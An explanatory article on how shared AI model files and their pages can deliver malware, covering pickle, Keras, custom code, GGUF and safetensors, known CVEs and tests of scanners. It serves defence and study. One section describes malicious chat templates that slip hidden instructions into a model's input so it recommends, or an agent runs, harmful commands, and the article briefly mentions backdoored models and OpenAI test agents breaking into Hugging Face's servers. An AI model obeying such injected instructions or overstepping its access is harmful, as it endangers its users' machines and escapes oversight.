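# Malware in shared AI model files and links, and why model-sharing platforms require accounts

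## Model files, sharing platforms and accounts

A publicly downloadable AI model is a folder of files. Someone who has trained a model, or altered an existing one, uploads the folder to a website, and other people download it and run the model on their own computers. Some of these folders, or the web pages around them, deliver malware, which is software that steals from, spies on or takes over the computer it runs on. The websites also require accounts for some activities, especially publishing. Keeping malware out is only one possible reason for this requirement.

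### The platforms

A model-sharing platform is a website where people publish and download models. The largest is the Hub, run by the American company Hugging Face. The Hub consists of repositories, which are folders that keep a history of every change to their files. Repositories can hold models, datasets or Spaces, which are small demonstration apps that visitors use in a browser.

Published figures for the size of the Hugging Face Hub differ. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Jensen Huang (2026), chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, reported that the Hub had more than 18 million users and 3 million models, with 500,000 datasets and a million apps. Hugging Face's own documentation lists over 2 million models, 1.5 million datasets and 1.5 million apps. The documentation is plainly out of date in places (further down, the same page counts its models in "dozens of thousands"), but that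 would hardly explain why it lists three times as many datasets as Huang. Any estimate of the share of the Hub's models that are malicious depends on which model count is used.

Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. Fortune reported the agreement in late August (*Nvidia agrees to buy Hugging Face*, 2026), and Huang announced it on 3 September, promising that the platform would stay open to every model builder and every make of chip. The sale has not closed, and the US Justice Department is examining whether it would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI (Stan, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, 2026). On 4 December, Nvidia was still aiming to close in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes (*Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*, 2026).

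Other platforms are smaller or more specialised than Hugging Face. Alibaba's ModelScope is its nearest Chinese counterpart, and many Chinese developers publish on both sites. Google's Kaggle hosts models alongside its data-science competitions. Civitai focuses on image generators. Ollama, a program for running language models on a personal computer, has its own model library.

### What the folder contains

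Weights, the numbers a model learned in training, make up nearly all of the size of a shared model's files. They are useless without information about how to arrange them, so a settings file records details such as the model's number of layers and vocabulary size. A tokenizer cuts text into short pieces, called tokens, and gives each one a number, because the model can only take in numbers.

Models meant for conversation also need a chat template, a small script that combines the messages so far into a single text for the model to read. Publishers ship their own templates because conventions differ, even between models derived from the same original. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* compares two models that different developers derived from Mistral-7B. The two models mark the start of a user's message differently, and either would perform far worse with the other's markers. Hugging Face's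 *Templates for Chat Models* explains that the templates are written in Jinja, a language for filling in text, and are distributed with the tokenizer.

Some folders also contain Python code. Most people load models with a software library. The best known, Hugging Face's Transformers, includes the code for many model designs. If a design is too new for the library, its publisher can supply the missing code in the repository. This is called custom model code, and reputable developers commonly use it.

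Model repositories vary in how many files they hold and whether they include code. One small language model with a standard design, Qwen2, has eleven files: four of weights, an index to them, and six for the settings and tokenizer. None of them is Python. Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights that the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 118 files totaling 1.56 terabytes, including more than 60 kilobytes of Python, enough to fill more than thirty printed pages. People who run models on a laptop often download a single file in the GGUF format, which contains the weights, settings, tokenizer and template.

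### One download, from page to running model

Suppose a student wants to try a language model at home. The model's page shows the platform's loading instructions and a description by the publisher. The publisher can write almost anything in that description, including instructions to run a setup script or download the "full version" from another site. If she follows them, a stranger's code runs on her computer before she has opened any model.

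The student also has to get the software that loads the model. The page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* lists several programs to choose from, and some of the options download a container, a ready-made software environment, from yet another supplier. All of this is other people's code, and although it is usually well known, the student is trusting it without checking it.

Downloading a model's files is harmless in itself, because it only copies them to the disk. Hugging Face's *Downloading models* lists the usual ways to do it: a few lines of Python supplied on the model's page, a command-line tool, and Git, the system programmers use to copy and track folders of code. Desktop apps such as LM Studio and Ollama can also fetch files directly from the Hub, so their users may never see the publisher's page.

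In the Transformers library, a single instruction both downloads a model and loads it, which leaves no natural pause to inspect the files. According to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, the library reads the model's settings, picks the matching architecture, builds a model with random weights, and then replaces those with the stored weights.

If the settings call for custom model code, the publisher's Python runs at this point with the same permissions as the student's own programs. Transformers blocks this by default unless she turns on a setting named trust_remote_code. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* recommends the setting only for repositories that the user trusts and whose code the user has read. However, the instructions on Kimi K3's page already have it turned on, and few people who copy them will first read thirty pages of Python.

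Loading a model's weights can also expose a computer to malware. The process involves deserialization, which turns a stored file back into objects in memory. A file in Python's pickle, an older format, can make the computer run code during this step. The Transformers library looks first for safetensors, a format that holds weights and descriptive data but no executable instructions. Other software on the same platform behaves differently. For example, Hugging Face's page on downloading shows how to load a model for scikit-learn, an older machine-learning library, with a tool built on pickle.

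A tokenizer can also include custom Python, which needs the same permission as other custom code. A chat template runs each time the student sends a message, within limits that the loading software sets. Kimi K3 formats chats in Python instead of using a template file. On Moonshot AI's page for the model, one user who tested a proposed substitute tokenizer that needed no custom code reported that it converted ordinary text correctly but could no longer format a chat. Someone who leaves trust_remote_code off may therefore lose part of what the model does.

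The student is still at risk after the first successful run. Unless she asks for a particular version, Transformers uses the latest one, and the publisher, or a thief who has taken over the publisher's account, may have changed the code since she read it. Hugging Face advises people who load custom code to specify the exact version they want. It also runs a malware scanner on every repository on the Hub, but still tells users to be careful.

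### Four kinds of attack under one name

Headlines about "malicious AI models" cover at least four kinds of attack. In each, the attacker wants to deliver a payload, the harmful program itself.

1. A model file runs code when software opens it. The victim does nothing beyond loading the model.
2. A repository contains a malicious script, either as custom model code or as a helper that the description tells people to run. The weights beside it may be perfectly sound.
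3. A page or link leads to malware that sits somewhere else. The page is a lure page: its job is to persuade, and there may be no working model behind it.
4. Attackers use the platform purely as storage. A program that reached the victim by some other path fetches its payload from a repository, because a well-known web address attracts less suspicion. The victim may have no interest in AI whatever.

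A single attack can combine several of these, such as a persuasive page with a script that downloads its payload from a third site. Distinguishing them is still useful because a remedy for one may not affect another. If everyone switched to safetensors, malicious code in weights files would stop working, but lure pages would still work. A scanner that checks every file on the Hub cannot detect a harmful file hosted on another website.

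A model that merely behaves badly is outside all four. It may give false answers, or its maker may have trained it to misbehave on a hidden cue, but loading it does not put a harmful program on anyone's computer. The same is true of models that help attackers. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models on the platform in July 2026 with tags indicating that their safeguards had been removed. Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to break into systems or write malicious code. In early October the company took down one that its maker had advertised for offensive hacking, while others with similar advertising stayed up, and it did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about the difference. These models may well do harm, but to people other than those who download them. The dispute is therefore over what a platform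 should allow, which a malware scanner could not settle.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's own servers. The target was Hugging Face itself, whereas malware in a shared model is aimed at the people who download it.

### Two kinds of account

A publisher account is the identity under which someone uploads files. A downloader account is one a person must log in to before downloading them. An anonymous download uses no account, and the platform receives little more than the internet address the request came from.

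Hugging Face requires a login for uploads and for private repositories, according to its *Hub Python Library documentation*. Most public models can be downloaded without an account, but anonymous visitors have a lower request limit. In September 2025, Hugging Face's *Hub Rate limits* listed limits of 3,000 file requests every five minutes for anonymous visitors, 5,000 for free accounts and 12,000 for paying individuals. Some models are gated, which means their authors have chosen to control access and users must log in and request it, according to a catalogue Hugging Face runs with Dell.

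Requiring publishers to have accounts lets a platform check who they are, hold back uploads from new publishers, or remove everything that one account has posted. Checks on a person or a file, before or after publication, are called vetting. Their value depends on how easily a banned publisher can return under a new name and how easily a thief can use another publisher's trusted name.

Requiring an account to download a file does not change the file, so users who log in still receive any malware it contains. The requirement does give the platform a record of who downloaded the file, which it could use to warn them later, and some control over licences and traffic. It is most likely to hinder attackers who store payloads on the platform, because their programs fetch the payloads with no one present to log in. Attackers could build a login into the program, but the platform would then have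 one account to shut down.

Downloader accounts also create a risk, because their access tokens can be stolen. Hugging Face tells users who hit its limits to pass their token, which works as a password for programs, to every library and app that downloads from the Hub. Malicious code on a user's machine can look for the token, and if the token permits uploads, whoever steals it can publish in the victim's name.

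### What the evidence can show

Claims about malware in shared models rest on very different kinds of evidence. Analysis of a file format can show that an attack is possible, but not whether anyone has tried it. Researchers test scanners on files they already know to be safe or malicious, so the scores apply to those files and may not hold for new attacks. The large numbers in the news come from scans of whole platforms. They are counts of flagged files, so they include false alarms and omit any malware the scanner could not recognise.

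Incident reports are the best proof that attackers use these methods, and often the only source on what the payload did. They cover only detected attacks, and many come from companies that sell protection against such attacks. Surveys and interviews record what people who download models believe and say they do, which may differ from what they do under a deadline. A platform's published rules show what it requires of its users, but much less about how strictly it checks. The most useful evidence on how accounts affect malware would be a comparison of one platform before and after it changed its account rules, with the same scanner running throughout.

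## How loading a model can run someone else's code

Saved model files differ in how much of the original program they contain. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) describes a range from files that store only weights, which are data, to files that store whole objects, some of them executable. The loading software rebuilds those objects when someone opens the file. This is convenient because the recipient gets a working model from a single command, but dangerous because whoever made the file has some control over what the recipient's computer does next. PyTorch is the main library for developing models, and its security policy, *SECURITY.md*, equates running an untrusted model with running untrusted code.

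Some attacks work as soon as the victim opens a file. Others need the victim's permission first, and others do nothing until a person, or an AI agent that can run commands, acts on the model's output.

### Pickle

Python programs work with objects, which bundle data with the functions that handle it. Pickle is Python's own format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding them, which a small interpreter inside Python carries out in order. Most of the instructions are routine, such as making a list, putting a number in it, or attaching it to an object. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) singles out two exceptions. One fetches a function by name from the software on the computer, and the other calls that function with values the file supplies.

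Legitimate model files also need instructions for finding and calling functions. Kellas and colleagues give the example of a library that keeps a model's weights in a special type of object. When the library saves the object, it records the name of a function that can read the weights back in, along with the input the function needs. When someone loads the file, Python calls the function and puts the result where the object should be.

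This is how pickle is meant to work, so there is no patch to wait for. Nobody could list in advance every kind of object that Python programmers would want to save, so pickle lets each kind specify the function that rebuilds it. Pickle can therefore store almost anything, which made it popular for models. Without the function calls, most of what people save with pickle would no longer load. Kellas and colleagues note that people have been publicising the danger since 2011.

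A malicious file uses the same instructions but names a different function. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* notes that a pickle can refer only to functions already on the computer. This restriction gives very little protection, because Python comes with functions that run any text as a program, and the file can supply the text.

The payload therefore runs while the file is opening, before the user has asked the model anything. The user may well not notice. In Hugging Face's demonstration, an added instruction printed a message on the screen, and then the original data loaded intact.

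PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* describes the library's usual format as an archive that stores the weights as raw numbers in separate entries, along with a pickle that records how to assemble them. Nearly all of the archive is harmless data, but loading it still means following the pickle's instructions.

Pickle remains common despite its reputation. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues examined the 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found pickle files in 44.9% of them. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 29 came only as pickle. Many of the other repositories offered both pickle and safetensors, often because the publisher had converted the model and kept the old file for people with older software. When a repository offers both, the file a user opens depends on the loading program.

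### PyTorch's restricted loading

PyTorch's developers could not abandon pickle without breaking a huge number of existing files, so they restricted what a pickle may do. Their loader replaces Python's pickle interpreter with a stricter one. When an instruction names a function, the loader checks the name against a short list of functions needed to rebuild weights and a few simple types of data. If the name is not on the list, loading stops with an error. Unlike ordinary pickle, the loader also never imports additional software while loading a file.

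Restricted loading was optional until it became the default in PyTorch 2.6, after warnings that began in version 2.4. The announcement, *BC-Breaking Change*, mentioned a recent case in which an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance had sabotaged model training on a large computer cluster, partly by putting code into saved model files. Because the attacker was an insider, a rule about downloading only from reputable publishers would not have helped.

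The restriction stops some harmless files from loading. A file that holds only weights should open as before. A file that holds a complete model object fails, as do many files with less common contents, unless the user approves the extra functions by name. Kellas and colleagues found at least one file that fails this way in 15.4% of the pickle-only repositories they sampled. PyTorch's error message describes two workarounds, both advised only for files from a trusted source. The user can approve the functions or, with much less work, turn the restriction off.

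Sometimes a library makes that choice for the user. The text-analysis library flair switches the restriction off inside its own loading function because its models need functions that are not on PyTorch's list. Anyone who loads a flair model in the documented way therefore loads it without the restriction, using ordinary pickle, whatever PyTorch's default is.

PyTorch's documentation lists two further limits of restricted loading. A file can still crash or overwhelm the program that opens it. The developers also cannot rule out memory corruption, in which malformed data overwrites memory it should not reach. Attackers can sometimes use this corruption to run code.

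Restricted loading is safe only if the list of functions and the handling of memory are free of mistakes, and it has had two flaws. BeyondMachines' *Critical remote code execution flaw reported in PyTorch Framework* describes CVE-2025-32434 (CVE numbers identify entries in a public catalogue of software flaws), which let a malicious file run code even with the restriction on. It affected versions up to 2.5.1, and version 2.6.0 fixed it. The second flaw came after restricted loading had become the default. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-24747 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, a malicious file could corrupt memory in versions before 2.10.0 and potentially run code. People who rely on restricted loading therefore need version 2.10.0 or later.

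Even when restricted loading works perfectly, it delivers only weights. The user still has to get the program that arranges those weights into a model. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, argue that weights-only formats merely move the problem of trust to whoever supplies that program. They are right about unusual designs, but the criticism is a little harsh for standard ones, where the program comes from a well-known library and not from the stranger who uploaded the weights.

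### Keras layers that hold code

Keras, a library closely tied to Google's TensorFlow, stores a whole model without using pickle for the overall structure. A .keras file is an archive that includes a description of the model in JSON, a plain-text data format. The description lists the model's layers (the successive steps of its calculation) and their settings. Keras reads this list and assembles the model from its built-in layers.

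When a model needs a step that Keras does not provide, the developer can write it in Python as a Lambda layer, and the model file can then contain that Python in compiled form. Lambda layers have ordinary uses, but Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, a page about a tool that inspects files on the Hub, warns that they can also be used to attack the person loading the model. The page adds that code inside a model file is not always malicious.

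Keras's defence is a setting called safe mode, which is on by default and blocks untrusted Lambda layers. If the user turns it off, the Python code stored in those layers can run as soon as the file opens. Nobody had registered a flaw in safe mode before Digregorio and colleagues examined it and found several.

Their first, CVE-2025-1550, let a .keras file run code even with safe mode on. Keras 3.9 fixed it by accepting functions only from trusted sources, mostly Keras itself. The team then found a way around that restriction, and Keras tightened its checks again. The third, simpler flaw was that Keras ignored the safe mode setting, without warning, when someone opened a model in the older .h5 format. Google's security team at first declined to fix this, telling the researchers that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary". The Keras developers disagreed and extended safe mode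 to the older format in version 3.11.3.

The same researchers found three more flaws in Skops, a format that Hugging Face introduced as a secure replacement for pickle in the machine-learning library scikit-learn. Skops also stores its description of the model in JSON, and it asks the user to approve any unfamiliar type of object before loading. In two of the three cases, Skops then used something slightly different from what the user had approved. Versions 0.12.0 and 0.13.0 fixed the flaws.

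Digregorio and colleagues conclude from this that a format's safety depends on how much it can express. JSON is only text, but if that text can name functions and the loading software calls them, the file can do what a pickle does, and safety depends on the checks made before each call.

More limited formats support their argument. ONNX, a format for moving models between libraries, describes a model using a fixed set of mathematical operations, which leaves an attacker few options. But many scikit-learn models cannot be converted to ONNX, and it is better suited to running a model than to training one further. TensorFlow's SavedModel format allows far more, including operations that access files and the network, and its developers advise against loading untrusted models. A malicious SavedModel can load without incident and then do harm when it runs.

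### Custom model code

Custom model code is Python stored openly in the repository instead of inside a data file. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) explains that platforms allow this because otherwise everyone who wanted to use a new design would have to rebuild it by hand.

Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, has the same trust_remote_code setting as Transformers. If a repository needs custom code and the setting is off, Diffusers stops, names the file and shows the user where to read it. This is an advantage over pickle, because programmers can read Python code without the special tools needed to inspect a pickle file.

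But a user cannot allow the code to define a model while forbidding it to read passwords or contact a server. Unless the user has specified a version, the permission also covers any code that the publisher adds later.

PyTorch has a similar feature, PyTorch Hub, which loads models from repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub by running a script from the repository. Up to PyTorch 2.10, it warned users about unfamiliar repositories but ran their code anyway. By default, users must now confirm before it runs code from a repository that isn't on a trusted list, according to the release notes in PyTorch's *pypi torch 2.11.0*.

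### Chat templates

Unlike custom model code, a chat template runs without the user's permission, but it can do much less than Python code. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) explains that llama.cpp and similar programs run templates in a restricted engine that does not use Python, so the older tricks for reaching the operating system through a template do not work there.

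A template controls the text that the model reads. It can add sentences that never appear in the chat window, either every time or only when the user mentions a certain subject. The model has no reliable way to tell these additions from genuine instructions. A malicious template could lead the model to recommend a harmful command to the user. If the model is an agent with command-line access, the template could add an instruction to run the command itself.

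This does harm only if the model follows the hidden instruction and then a person copies the command or an agent executes it. These conditions are not very demanding, since people ask models for commands in order to run them, and many agents run commands with little supervision. Düzgün credits the company Pillar Security with demonstrating hidden template instructions in July 2025, and Fogel and colleagues with measuring the attack in 2026 on 18 models and four programs for running them. In November 2026, Düzgün found the attack in use on Hugging Face.

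Neither trust_remote_code nor PyTorch's restricted loading affects templates, because templates are not Python code or weights. Templates are plain text, so the most direct check is to read them. If a model is a copy or variant of a well-known one, the user can compare its template with the original.

### Unread space in GGUF files

A GGUF file has a fixed layout. It starts with a short header, then a table of settings that includes the chat template. A second table gives the position of each tensor, a block of numbers that forms part of the model's weights. The numbers themselves follow after a little padding.

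Programs such as llama.cpp and LM Studio read the parts of the file that these tables point to and ignore the rest. If someone adds bytes after the last tensor, the model loads and behaves as before, without a warning. The extra bytes could be anything, including a complete malicious program.

Loading the model doesn't touch the hidden program, so something else has to extract it from the file and start it, such as a command that the user copies or malware already on the machine. The space is useful to an attacker mainly as storage, because the payload reaches the computer inside a file that the victim wanted. A template can be used to get the user to run a command that extracts and starts the program, and Düzgün found one campaign that used both a hidden program and such a template.

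In principle, the surplus is easy to remove. The tables show exactly where the model's data ends, so a program can copy the legitimate parts into a new file and leave out the rest. Düzgün has published a tool that does this without changing the weights.

### What safetensors rules out, and what it leaves open

A safetensors file consists of a header that lists each tensor's name, type, shape and position, followed by the tensors' numbers. The format has no instruction for calling a function and nowhere to put compiled Python, so its loader has no forbidden instructions to recognise and refuse, unlike PyTorch's restricted loader.

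According to Düzgün, the loader also rejects any file that the declared tensors do not fill exactly, so safetensors files lack the hiding place found in GGUF files. In March 2023, the non-profit research group EleutherAI hired the security company Trail of Bits to review the format. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) found that anyone could append data to a safetensors file and the library at the time would still accept it.

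They worried less about hidden payloads than about files that are valid in two formats at once. With enough spare room, an attacker could build a file that works as both a safetensors file and a Keras model, so that two programs opening it would load different models. A company might test one model and unknowingly deploy the other. Requiring every byte to belong to a declared tensor prevents this by leaving no room for a second model.

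The reviewers found ten issues and rated none of them high severity. One was that the tool for converting PyTorch files to safetensors could itself run malicious code. This is hard to avoid when the original is a pickle, because the tool has to read the weights from the old file before it can write them to the new one. Converting a suspicious model on one's own computer is therefore no safer than loading it, unless the converter restricts what the pickle can do.

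Safetensors has since become more or less the official alternative. SecurityBrief US reported that the PyTorch Foundation, which oversees PyTorch, has adopted it as a project. But its guarantee covers only the weights file, not the separate files that hold the chat template, settings and any custom model code. A user who checks only the format of the weights will miss a malicious script in one of those other files.

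### Do safe settings make loading safe?

For about six months, code from a model repository could run for some users of Transformers even when trust_remote_code was off. Many organisations require the setting to be off on the assumption that this prevents anything in the repository from running.

The flaw was CVE-2026-4372. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated remote code execution in HuggingFace transformers via config injection* traces it to version 4.56.0, released in August 2025, and finds it in every release up to 5.2.x. It affected computers that also had the optional kernels package, which speeds up models on graphics chips. On those computers, a model with a doctored settings file could run an attacker's code as soon as the user loaded it, without warning and even with trust_remote_code off. The format of the weights made no difference. The attacker could then read whatever the user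 could read, including cloud passwords, access keys and private source code.

Hugging Face fixed the flaw in version 5.3.0 on 4 March 2026, ten days after Pluto reported it. The new version blocks the settings involved and requires trust_remote_code before it loads kernels from outside Hugging Face's official collection. Pluto would have preferred a list of permitted settings to a list of forbidden ones, since the developers may overlook a dangerous setting. Digregorio and colleagues' experience with Keras suggests that lists of permitted items can also fail, though they give an attacker fewer options.

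Users heard about the problem late. The release notes mentioned a security fix in one line among routine changes, and the public CVE entry appeared 81 days after the fix. Nearly three months after version 5.3.0 came out, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly Transformers downloads. GCVE's copy of the entry, *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto's narrower range is more convincing because Pluto identified the change that introduced the flaw, but the remedy is the same in either case.

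Pluto reported 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions, and SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model* (2026) repeated the figure. It is a poor measure of how many people were at risk, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly and the flaw also required the kernels package, which had about 1.7 million downloads over the same period. Pluto plausibly responds that the people who install kernels run the most valuable machines, but its report describes no actual attack that used the flaw. In early September 2026, the forecast attached to GCVE's record put the chance of exploitation within the next month at about 0.5%.

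Zaban and Shani (2026), in *FaceHugger*, describe two flaws that they found in Diffusers and a group of three related ones that another researcher reported. The CVE catalogue lists these flaws as CVE-2026-44827, CVE-2026-45804 and CVE-2026-44513. All of them let custom code run without the user's permission because Diffusers looked for custom code at one stage and loaded it at another, and what it found could differ from what it loaded. CVE-2026-45804 was less practical to exploit than the others because it depended on precise timing and would have affected only a fraction of the people who downloaded a model.

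Version 0.38.0 of Diffusers, released on 30 April 2026, fixed all of these flaws by moving the check to the point where the code loads. Anyone with an earlier version should upgrade. Zaban and Shani also reported a related weakness in Transformers, which affects people who have already given permission. In some cases the library may fetch newer code than the version it first looked at, print a warning, and run the code anyway. Hugging Face has acknowledged the report, and users can protect themselves by specifying the exact version of the code.

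A milder flaw affects Transformers 4.49.0 to 5.8.1. *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk prior to consent* (2026), a notice from CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon University centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, explains that one feature copies a repository's Python file onto the user's disk before asking for permission. The file does not run unless the user agrees, but it stays on the disk if the user refuses. CERT/CC warns that a later, trusted model load might then use the file where several jobs share the same storage. No patch existed when the notice appeared on 1 September 2026, so CERT/CC advised users to check or clear the folder where the library keeps such files.

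PyTorch, Keras, Transformers and Diffusers have all had a safe setting that a malicious model could get past. These settings are still worth keeping on, because finding a new flaw in a loading library is much harder than putting a payload in a pickle, and upgrading fixed each of the known flaws. But a safe setting is a weak assurance if the software is out of date, and even up-to-date software may contain a flaw that hasn't been fixed.

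For this reason, Pluto Security recommends loading models in an isolated environment that holds no passwords or keys and cannot freely contact the internet. This limits the damage from all attacks that run when a file is opened, including ones nobody has found yet. It gives less protection against an attack through a chat template, because the user may copy the model's suggested command and run it outside the isolated environment.

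### Formats, what can run and what prevents it

| Format or file | What can run, and when | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle, including most PyTorch .pt and .pth files | Almost any function on the computer, as the file opens | Restricted loading in PyTorch 2.10.0 or later; choosing safetensors instead |
| Keras (.keras and .h5) | Python stored in Lambda layers, as the file opens | Safe mode in Keras 3.11.3 or later, as a partial barrier |
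| TensorFlow SavedModel | Operations that can reach files and the network, when the model runs | Isolating the program that runs the model |
| ONNX | A fixed set of mathematical operations | The fixed set itself, unless the user adds outside extensions |
| Custom model code | Any Python, once the user permits it | Keeping trust_remote_code off, with Transformers 5.3.0 or later and Diffusers 0.38.0 or later; otherwise reading the code and specifying its version |
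| Chat template, in GGUF or a separate file | Text-handling instructions before each reply; a payload runs only if a person or agent acts on the model's output | Reading the template or restoring the original; approving an agent's commands one by one |
| Surplus bytes in GGUF | Nothing on loading; a hidden program needs something else to extract and start it | Rebuilding the file without the surplus |
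| safetensors | Nothing in the file | The format has no instructions, and its loader rejects surplus bytes; other files in the repository need their own checks |

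## Tests of scanners and safer loading methods

Few people who download a model will read its pickle instructions or Python code. They rely on a scanner, which inspects the file before it opens, or on a restricted loader, which refuses certain instructions while the file opens. Either one can let a malicious file through or block a harmless one. Blocking harmless files also weakens security, because people who get too many false alarms start to ignore them, and libraries such as flair switch the protection off.

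### Forbidden lists and permitted lists

The simplest scanners compare the functions named in a pickle file with a list of forbidden ones. ModelScan, an open-source tool from Protect AI, works mainly this way. An attacker can evade such a scanner by finding one dangerous function that the list omits. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) argues that a complete list is impossible in practice because it would have to cover virtually every Python library.

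Lists of forbidden functions also cause false alarms, because harmless and malicious files can use the same function. Python's getattr, for example, fetches a named part of an object. Files for YOLO models, which identify things in pictures, use it to rebuild the model, but an attacker could use it to fetch something dangerous. A scanner that checks only the function's name can't distinguish the two uses.

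A tool that uses a permitted list rejects any function not on the list. It can therefore stop a previously unseen attack, provided that every function on the list is harmless. PyTorch's restricted loading works this way. Such a tool also rejects models from honest publishers if they need an unlisted function.

PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines the two kinds of list. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) ran it on 697 harmless models and got false alarms on 177 (25%). The rate for ordinary models may well be lower, because most of the models tested had no valid scan result on Hugging Face and some were included because the platform had wrongly marked them unsafe.

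Researchers have repeatedly got malicious files past scanners. Ali and Case (2026) collected 29 published examples in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, and none of the four existing scanners they compared caught them all.

### PickleBall

Kellas and colleagues observed that the functions a model needs depend on the library that produced it. A single list of permitted functions for all models will therefore be too short for some libraries and longer than necessary for others. Their tool, PickleBall, analyses each library's source code to write a separate list for that library before it receives the model.

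The user first tells PickleBall what class of object the file should contain. A class is Python's term for a kind of object, and its definition in the library describes most of the object's parts. PickleBall then works through a queue of classes, beginning with that one:

1. If the class names a special function for rebuilding its objects, PickleBall permits that function and adds the classes of the function's inputs to the queue.
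2. If it does not, PickleBall permits the class itself and adds its subclasses and the classes of its parts to the queue.
3. When the queue is empty, the analysis is finished.

This produces a list of things the file may fetch and a much shorter list of functions it may call. For flair, the lists had 1,186 and 62 entries.

A modified version of pickle then enforces the lists while the model loads. If the file references something that is not permitted, PickleBall substitutes an inert placeholder and raises an error only if the program later tries to use it. This helps because many model files contain leftovers from training that are not needed to run the model. Twelve flair models in the test loaded successfully even though PickleBall's analysis had missed some of what they contained.

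The analysis is not fully automatic. Python lets a program add new parts to an object while it runs, so the source code does not always show everything a saved model will contain. The team also had to edit five of the 16 libraries by hand, changing about 10 to 100 lines in each, because their analysis software could not handle some of the code.

For the test, Kellas and colleagues gathered 252 harmless models from those 16 libraries, each with at least 100 downloads a month. They also assembled 84 malicious models. Earlier scanning projects had found 82 of these on Hugging Face, and the team built the other two to get past scanners. A harmless model passed if it loaded and gave the same output as it did without protection.

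PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models and correctly loaded 201 of the 252 harmless ones (79.8%). PyTorch's restricted loading also blocked every malicious model, but it loaded only 157 harmless ones (62.3%). ModelScan raised false alarms on 16 harmless models and missed nine malicious ones.

PickleBall loaded 79.8% of the test models, but its success rate varied sharply between libraries. It loaded every model from 11 of the 16 libraries, while 44 of its 51 failures were YOLO models, mostly because their files used inconsistent names for the same functions. PyTorch's loader rejected all 95 models from flair, the speech library PyAnnote and two versions of YOLO. PickleBall loaded 46 of those but failed on two models from another library that PyTorch's loader had accepted. The two tools gave the same results on the 76 models from sentence_transformers. PickleBall did better than PyTorch's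 loader on YOLO models but was still unreliable.

PickleBall adds little delay. It made loading about 2% slower and took a median of 14 seconds to analyse a library. It has to repeat that analysis only when the library changes.

PyTorch's much simpler list also achieved a perfect score against malicious models, which makes PickleBall's result a little less impressive. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might find a harmful way to combine permitted functions, though they know of no such attack. PickleBall also covers only the pickle format, so it would not stop a malicious script elsewhere in the repository.

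### Fickling

Trail of Bits made a single list of permitted functions for machine learning as a whole. The company examined 3,000 pickle files from the most downloaded repositories on Hugging Face and found that most of them used the same few functions. Its staff reviewed these by hand and permitted the harmless ones. A function fails the review if, for example, it can run code, even indirectly, or open another pickle file. The list is part of Fickling, the company's free tool for analysing pickle files.

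In Trail of Bits' test, Fickling caught 100% of the malicious files and passed 99% of the clean ones. The company made the malicious files by inserting payloads into clean files. The clean files came from public Hugging Face repositories, as did the files used to write the list, and the company does not say whether the two sets overlapped. The 99% figure is therefore most convincing for popular models and could be too high for obscure ones.

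Other researchers got far worse results from Fickling. When Qin and colleagues ran it, it flagged 99.6% of harmless models. Ali and Case ran it on the models that Kellas and colleagues had collected, and it flagged all 252 harmless models but only two of the 84 malicious ones.

Qin and colleagues most likely got the first result because they used Fickling's default list, which they say permits only a few basic Python functions. The list for machine learning is part of a feature that users have to turn on. Ali and Case attribute their result partly to problems Fickling has reading PyTorch's archives, and the same version caught 80% of a different group of malicious models. Neither study seems to have tested the list that Trail of Bits described, but both show what can happen when someone uses the tool with its default settings.

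### JFrog and the 96% claim

JFrog, which sells software security tools, added its own scanner to Hugging Face in March 2025. In its announcement, JFrog (2025) claimed that the scanner eliminates 96% of the false alarms from existing scanners on the platform. It also claimed that more than 96% of the models that pickle scanning marked unsafe were harmless. News reports could easily confuse these two claims, but a high rate of false alarms in other scanners does not prove that JFrog's scanner removes them.

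The claim about other scanners is plausible because malicious models are rare. If one model in a thousand is malicious, a scanner that performs as ModelScan did in Kellas and colleagues' test would correctly flag about 89 of 100,000 models and wrongly flag about 6,300. More than 98% of its alarms would be false. Ali and Case found a similar result in practice. Four scanners together flagged 565 of 10,000 models from Hugging Face, and manual inspection confirmed only eight as malicious.

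JFrog's claim about its own product has much less support. JFrog's announcement omits how many models the company tested and how many malicious ones its scanner missed. The number missed matters because a scanner that never flagged anything would also have no false alarms.

JFrog's scanner uses a sensible method. It extracts the code from a model file, turns it back into readable form and examines how the code uses a suspicious function. If getattr only fetches part of the model, the scanner should let it pass. JFrog criticises other scanners for flagging every Keras model with a Lambda layer, whatever the layer contains. But when Digregorio and colleagues uploaded two Keras models with Lambda layers that did nothing, JFrog's scanner marked both as unsafe. Two files are too few to disprove JFrog's figure of 96%, but they are a reason not to accept it without independent evidence.

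### Tracing what a model does

A different approach is to run the model in an isolated environment and record its requests to the operating system, such as opening a file, starting a program or connecting to another computer. A payload usually has to make such requests to cause harm, however well the attacker has disguised it. Tracing them should therefore catch unfamiliar attacks without flagging harmless models for using an unusual function.

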